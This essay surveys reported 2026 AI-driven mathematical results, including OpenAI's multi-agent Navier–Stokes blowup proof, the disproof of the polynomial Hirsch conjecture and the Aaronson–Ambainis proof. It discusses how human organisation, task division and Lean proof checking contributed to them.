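The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to whoever settled whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. A and B require a proof that this never happens, while C and D require an example in which it does, which may include a smooth outside force on the fluid.

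OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents proved C and D. On 1 September, OpenAI's staff set agents to work on every open Millennium problem, in groups whose members could message one another. They gave some groups the versions of Navier–Stokes that require a proof and others the versions that require a counterexample. They also posed easier problems, including whether a fluid with no outside force could blow up under the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction. Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that it could.

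The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They also used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful insights, and passed these on in new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

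People therefore made the broadest divisions. They separated the versions of the problem, posed an easier related problem (a method Polya recommended) and decided when to pool results. OpenAI does not describe how the agents in the successful group divided up the proof. The agents do not seem to have told each other most of what they did. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens.

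An outside force makes the problem easier in one respect. For a fluid of density 1, the force that a flow needs is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u,

where u is the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity, or internal friction. The first two terms are the acceleration of the moving fluid, and the others account for pressure and friction. Instead of solving the equation for an unknown flow, a mathematician can choose a flow that doesn't compress the fluid and calculate the force afterwards. But if the speed grows without limit, so do the terms on the right, and normally the force does too. To keep the force smooth, these enormous terms have to cancel almost perfectly.

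The finished proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs such a flow in stages. The main flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. The proof then adds corrections for the remaining error and finally confines the force to a limited region. Each stage depends on the last because it starts from the error left over, but a stage may need to pass on little more than a bound on the size of that error, which would be a narrow interface.

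### Who thought of pushing the fluid

The idea of using the force came from people. Most experts leave the force out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow can blow up. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised the force might be enough to cause a blow-up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University later took up their approach with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with him privately. With much help from language models, they proved in August that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force.

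Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about this work and adopted the same method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denies that it influenced the company's proof. He says the agents solved the Euler problem by completely different means, though their Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, as Scientific American reports. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of a breakthrough prompted its effort, but says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. At first, OpenAI could not entirely rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

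The dispute matters greatly for credit, but less for what solving the problem took. On either account, people began the line of research that the method belongs to. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have found the published part of that research themselves. They would still have had to recognise that it was useful and complete a very difficult construction. The mathematician Terence Tao thought on 7 September that the pair were close enough that finishing looked feasible, according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*.

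If the agents did use different methods, the Euler proof is better evidence that they could find their own approach. It also took about a hundredth as many agents. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that Navier–Stokes can blow up with no outside force, as Tao described on his blog. Their result is stronger than the one from 10,000 agents, and the two of them obtained it with heavy use of AI, though they had the advantage of working after OpenAI published its proof.

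### One prompt per problem

In October OpenAI took almost the opposite approach. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI then posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the total. For most of these problems, nobody split up the question, passed on insights or chose a promising direction while the model worked. This is strong evidence that an able model can solve some open problems without people breaking them into parts.

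The model may still have divided the work, because a single prompt can start a whole team of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an earlier OpenAI system, used 64 agents in parallel to prove the cycle double cover conjecture in just under an hour. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one connection is removed has a collection of loops that together use each connection exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces do this, since every edge borders two faces.

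Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said the proof is "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s" and traced its core ideas back at least to a 1983 paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. He suspects that people tried the natural version of the approach, saw it fail and gave up, while the AI kept trying small variations. If so, the 64 agents may have helped mainly by making more attempts, not by solving separate parts. Bloom expects that existing theory and patience will solve other open problems, though probably only a small proportion of them.

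The unit distance problem, which another OpenAI model solved earlier in 2026, required a less obvious connection between ideas. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős conjectured. Specialists knew these ideas well, but OpenAI's researchers were surprised that the ideas had consequences for geometry, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*.

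The knowledge the model needed was already available, as it was for Gick and Holyoak's participants. Unlike most of them, the model made the connection without a hint, and between fields that few people know equally well. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, which supports the argument for general ability. The result can also support the argument for shared structure, since it shows that two distant fields had more in common than specialists thought.

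### From a discovery to a program

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of a quantity when every limit is a simple sum. For example, a baker with limited flour and oven time might need to decide how much bread and cake to make for the highest profit. With two products, the possible plans form a polygon, and one of its corners is always a best plan. With more products, the plans form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions. The simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems, starts at a corner and moves along edges to better corners.

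In the 1950s Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d steps along the edges of a flat-sided shape are always enough to get from any corner to any other, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and three steps are enough. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more steps than Hirsch's limit. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows any limit that grows no faster than a fixed power of n and d. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI disproved this conjecture on 24 November 2026, showing that for every such limit, some shape needs more steps.

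So no solver, however able, can find a rule for choosing the next corner that makes a simplex method fast on every problem if the method visits only exact corners. But Huiberts thinks this matters little in practice. The shapes in the proof have an unimaginable number of dimensions, and real simplex software does not stick to exact corners. For example, it changes the limits slightly, and Huiberts and others had already shown that a simplex method that does this runs in polynomial time.

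*Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026), published in February, had avoided the obstacle in another way, by considering walks that may cut through the inside of the shape as long as they move in directions that edges could take. It proves a polynomial limit on the number of steps these walks need. The problem is the same, but the extra moves make a short route possible, much as drawing outside the square does in the nine-dot puzzle. A solver still needs a way to find that route.

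On the same day as the Hirsch disproof, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method had already shown that the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but the number of arithmetic operations in that method can grow with the number of digits in the data. If the bakery's prices went from three digits to thirty, the method might need more additions and multiplications, and each could take longer. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the numbers of variables and limits.

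This is the clearest case of one discovery giving everyone a program. Specialists had failed for decades to find the algorithm, but people can run it without understanding linear programming. The immediate savings may be small, because existing software already solves most practical linear programs quickly.

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested whether a model can write such programs for the more ordinary problems of managing inventory, queues and product ranges. In the more demanding test, the model saw only a description of the type of problem and rough ranges for the numbers, and had to write an algorithm that Baek then applied unchanged to particular cases. From one prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol produced algorithms that matched or beat the best existing methods in almost every case. Performance improved sharply between models released less than eight months apart, so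 the ability to write a good program still depended on the model.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that he organised crowds to work on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and the sunflower conjecture in 2015 and 2016, through Polymath projects. Neither crowd settled its question, but OpenAI's November papers settle both. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much organisation lay behind its success, so although it seems to favour ability over numbers, the comparison remains uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, points out that the company has not disclosed the computing time, the prompts or the amount of human steering.

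### A division that people made in 2009

In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. *The Quantum Insider* reports that the startup's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already done an important part of the decomposition. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009) showed that the answer to a question about computers would follow from one statement about polynomials.

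Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits and reads the string T times. The probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree d at most 2T. A bit's influence is how much the polynomial changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial always stays between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably, at least one bit has substantial influence.

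This lets an ordinary computer imitate the quantum one. The ordinary computer reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats these steps with the resulting simpler polynomial. When the polynomial hardly varies any more, the computer can stop and use its average value. With a suitable measure of influence, the influences of all the bits add up to at most d at the start, and reading a bit lowers the total by that bit's influence on average. If every bit it reads has an influence of at least δ, the computer needs at most d/δ reads on average.

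For example, if T is 10, d is at most 20. With δ = 0.01, the ordinary computer needs at most 2,000 reads on average. This is far more than 10, but the conjecture implies that the number grows only polynomially. The theorem therefore rules out an exponential saving in reads on most random inputs.

This case clearly shows methods carrying over between fields, because Aaronson and Ambainis had turned a problem about quantum computers into one about polynomials. This made the remaining part precise enough for an AI system to work on without having to invent the connection. But that part was still the hardest, and everyone who had tried it since 2009 had failed to solve it.

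### Proof checkers and subgoals

Long proofs written by many agents would be hard to trust if a person had to read every line. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a theorem only if each step follows from its axioms and from results it has already checked. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which took another 17 hours.

A checker makes it safer to divide a problem because people can use a checked result from its statement alone, without reading or trusting its proof. Lean can also test a division before anyone solves the parts. For example, to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 for every odd number n, a solver might propose to prove that it is a multiple of 4 and a multiple of 6. Both claims are true, but they are not enough, since 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24. If the solver puts placeholders where the two proofs should go, Lean will still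 reject the step that combines them. With 3 and 8 instead, that step works, and the solver can start on the parts. Lean quickly exposes divisions whose parts don't add up to the whole, but it does not supply Leibniz's missing art of dividing.

Hilbert, a system that Varambally and colleagues described in 2025, repeatedly splits a problem into smaller ones. A general language model sketches a proof in ordinary mathematical language and turns it into subgoals in Lean. A smaller model trained to write Lean proofs then attempts each subgoal. If that model fails, the system splits the subgoal again. Lean checks the results. Hilbert solved 462 of the 660 university competition problems in PutnamBench, or 70%. Goedel-Prover-V2, the specialised model it used for the small proofs, had solved 86 on its own, or about 13%.

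The gap is large, but splitting problems into subgoals does not explain all of it. Hilbert also used the general model and made many more model calls. A fairer test would keep the number of calls equal and remove only the subgoals.

Checkers also have limits. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. A checker catches that kind of mistake, but the Xena Project reported that only about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for one. The formal statement may also be narrower than the claim in the paper. One of OpenAI's November results is that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows essentially as n^(9/4). The Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the paper's lower limit allows division, while the Lean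 version covers only calculations without division.

### A discovery that nobody announced

The multiplication proof also draws on the seemingly unrelated problem of checking whether a list contains the same item twice. If anyone could multiply tables faster than the new limit, they could also build impossibly small circuits for checking lists. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, several other November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables that can have more than two dimensions. These connections support the claim that hard problems share structure, and suggest that AI systems are beginning to add large pieces to the library.

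An intermediate result in a proof is useful to others only if someone notices it. The researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a result in the middle of the multiplication proof that may be as important as the main theorem. It shows that a circuit needs at least n(log n)^a logic gates, for some positive constant a, to find a repeated item in a list of n items. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems and general circuits had grown only in proportion to n. OpenAI had not presented the result separately, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed its importance, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports.

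The model may simply have followed its prompt, which asked it to study multiplication. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. Staff graded the answers by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

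These weaknesses would do less harm in mathematics, because a checker rejects a bad first attempt and the problem statement defines what counts as an answer. In Epoch AI's work, the task includes choosing what to look for and deciding which result matters. Some of the difference in performance may come from the verifier and the clarity of the question rather than the difficulty of the reasoning. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so models can also do well outside mathematics when the task is clear enough.

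### With and without the organisation

The published facts about Navier–Stokes don't show what would have happened without the large group. OpenAI describes no run in which one agent, or a hundred, worked on the problem with the same model and the same 130 billion tokens. The staff also replaced the model with a further-trained version during the effort, gave the agents the Euler proof and pooled the groups' insights. Any of these steps could have been decisive. Using many agents may have mattered mostly because it let them work through so many tokens in less than four days.

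The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture, which two Microsoft researchers, Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang, proved in October with the help of AI agents. According to the conjecture, the most efficient flat cut dividing a convex shape in two is worse than the most efficient cut of any form by at most a constant factor, however many dimensions the shape has.

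Several agents explored different directions in parallel, while the researchers judged the results and dropped the failures. After more than 100 approaches, they had a promising criterion. The researchers then noticed that they could apply it recursively, using each estimate to obtain a better one. This first reduced the dependence on the number of dimensions to an iterated logarithm, which counts how many times one must take the logarithm to bring a number down to 1. This count is only about 5 even when the number of dimensions has almost 20,000 digits. The researchers removed the dependence altogether by refining the estimates again and showing that the errors shrink fast enough.

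AI attempts without people failed on a comparable total token budget, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026). This is good evidence that extra computation did not make up for the researchers' contribution. But the researchers supplied both the direction and the decisive idea, so the comparison can't separate the value of organising the agents from the value of having two able mathematicians work on the problem.
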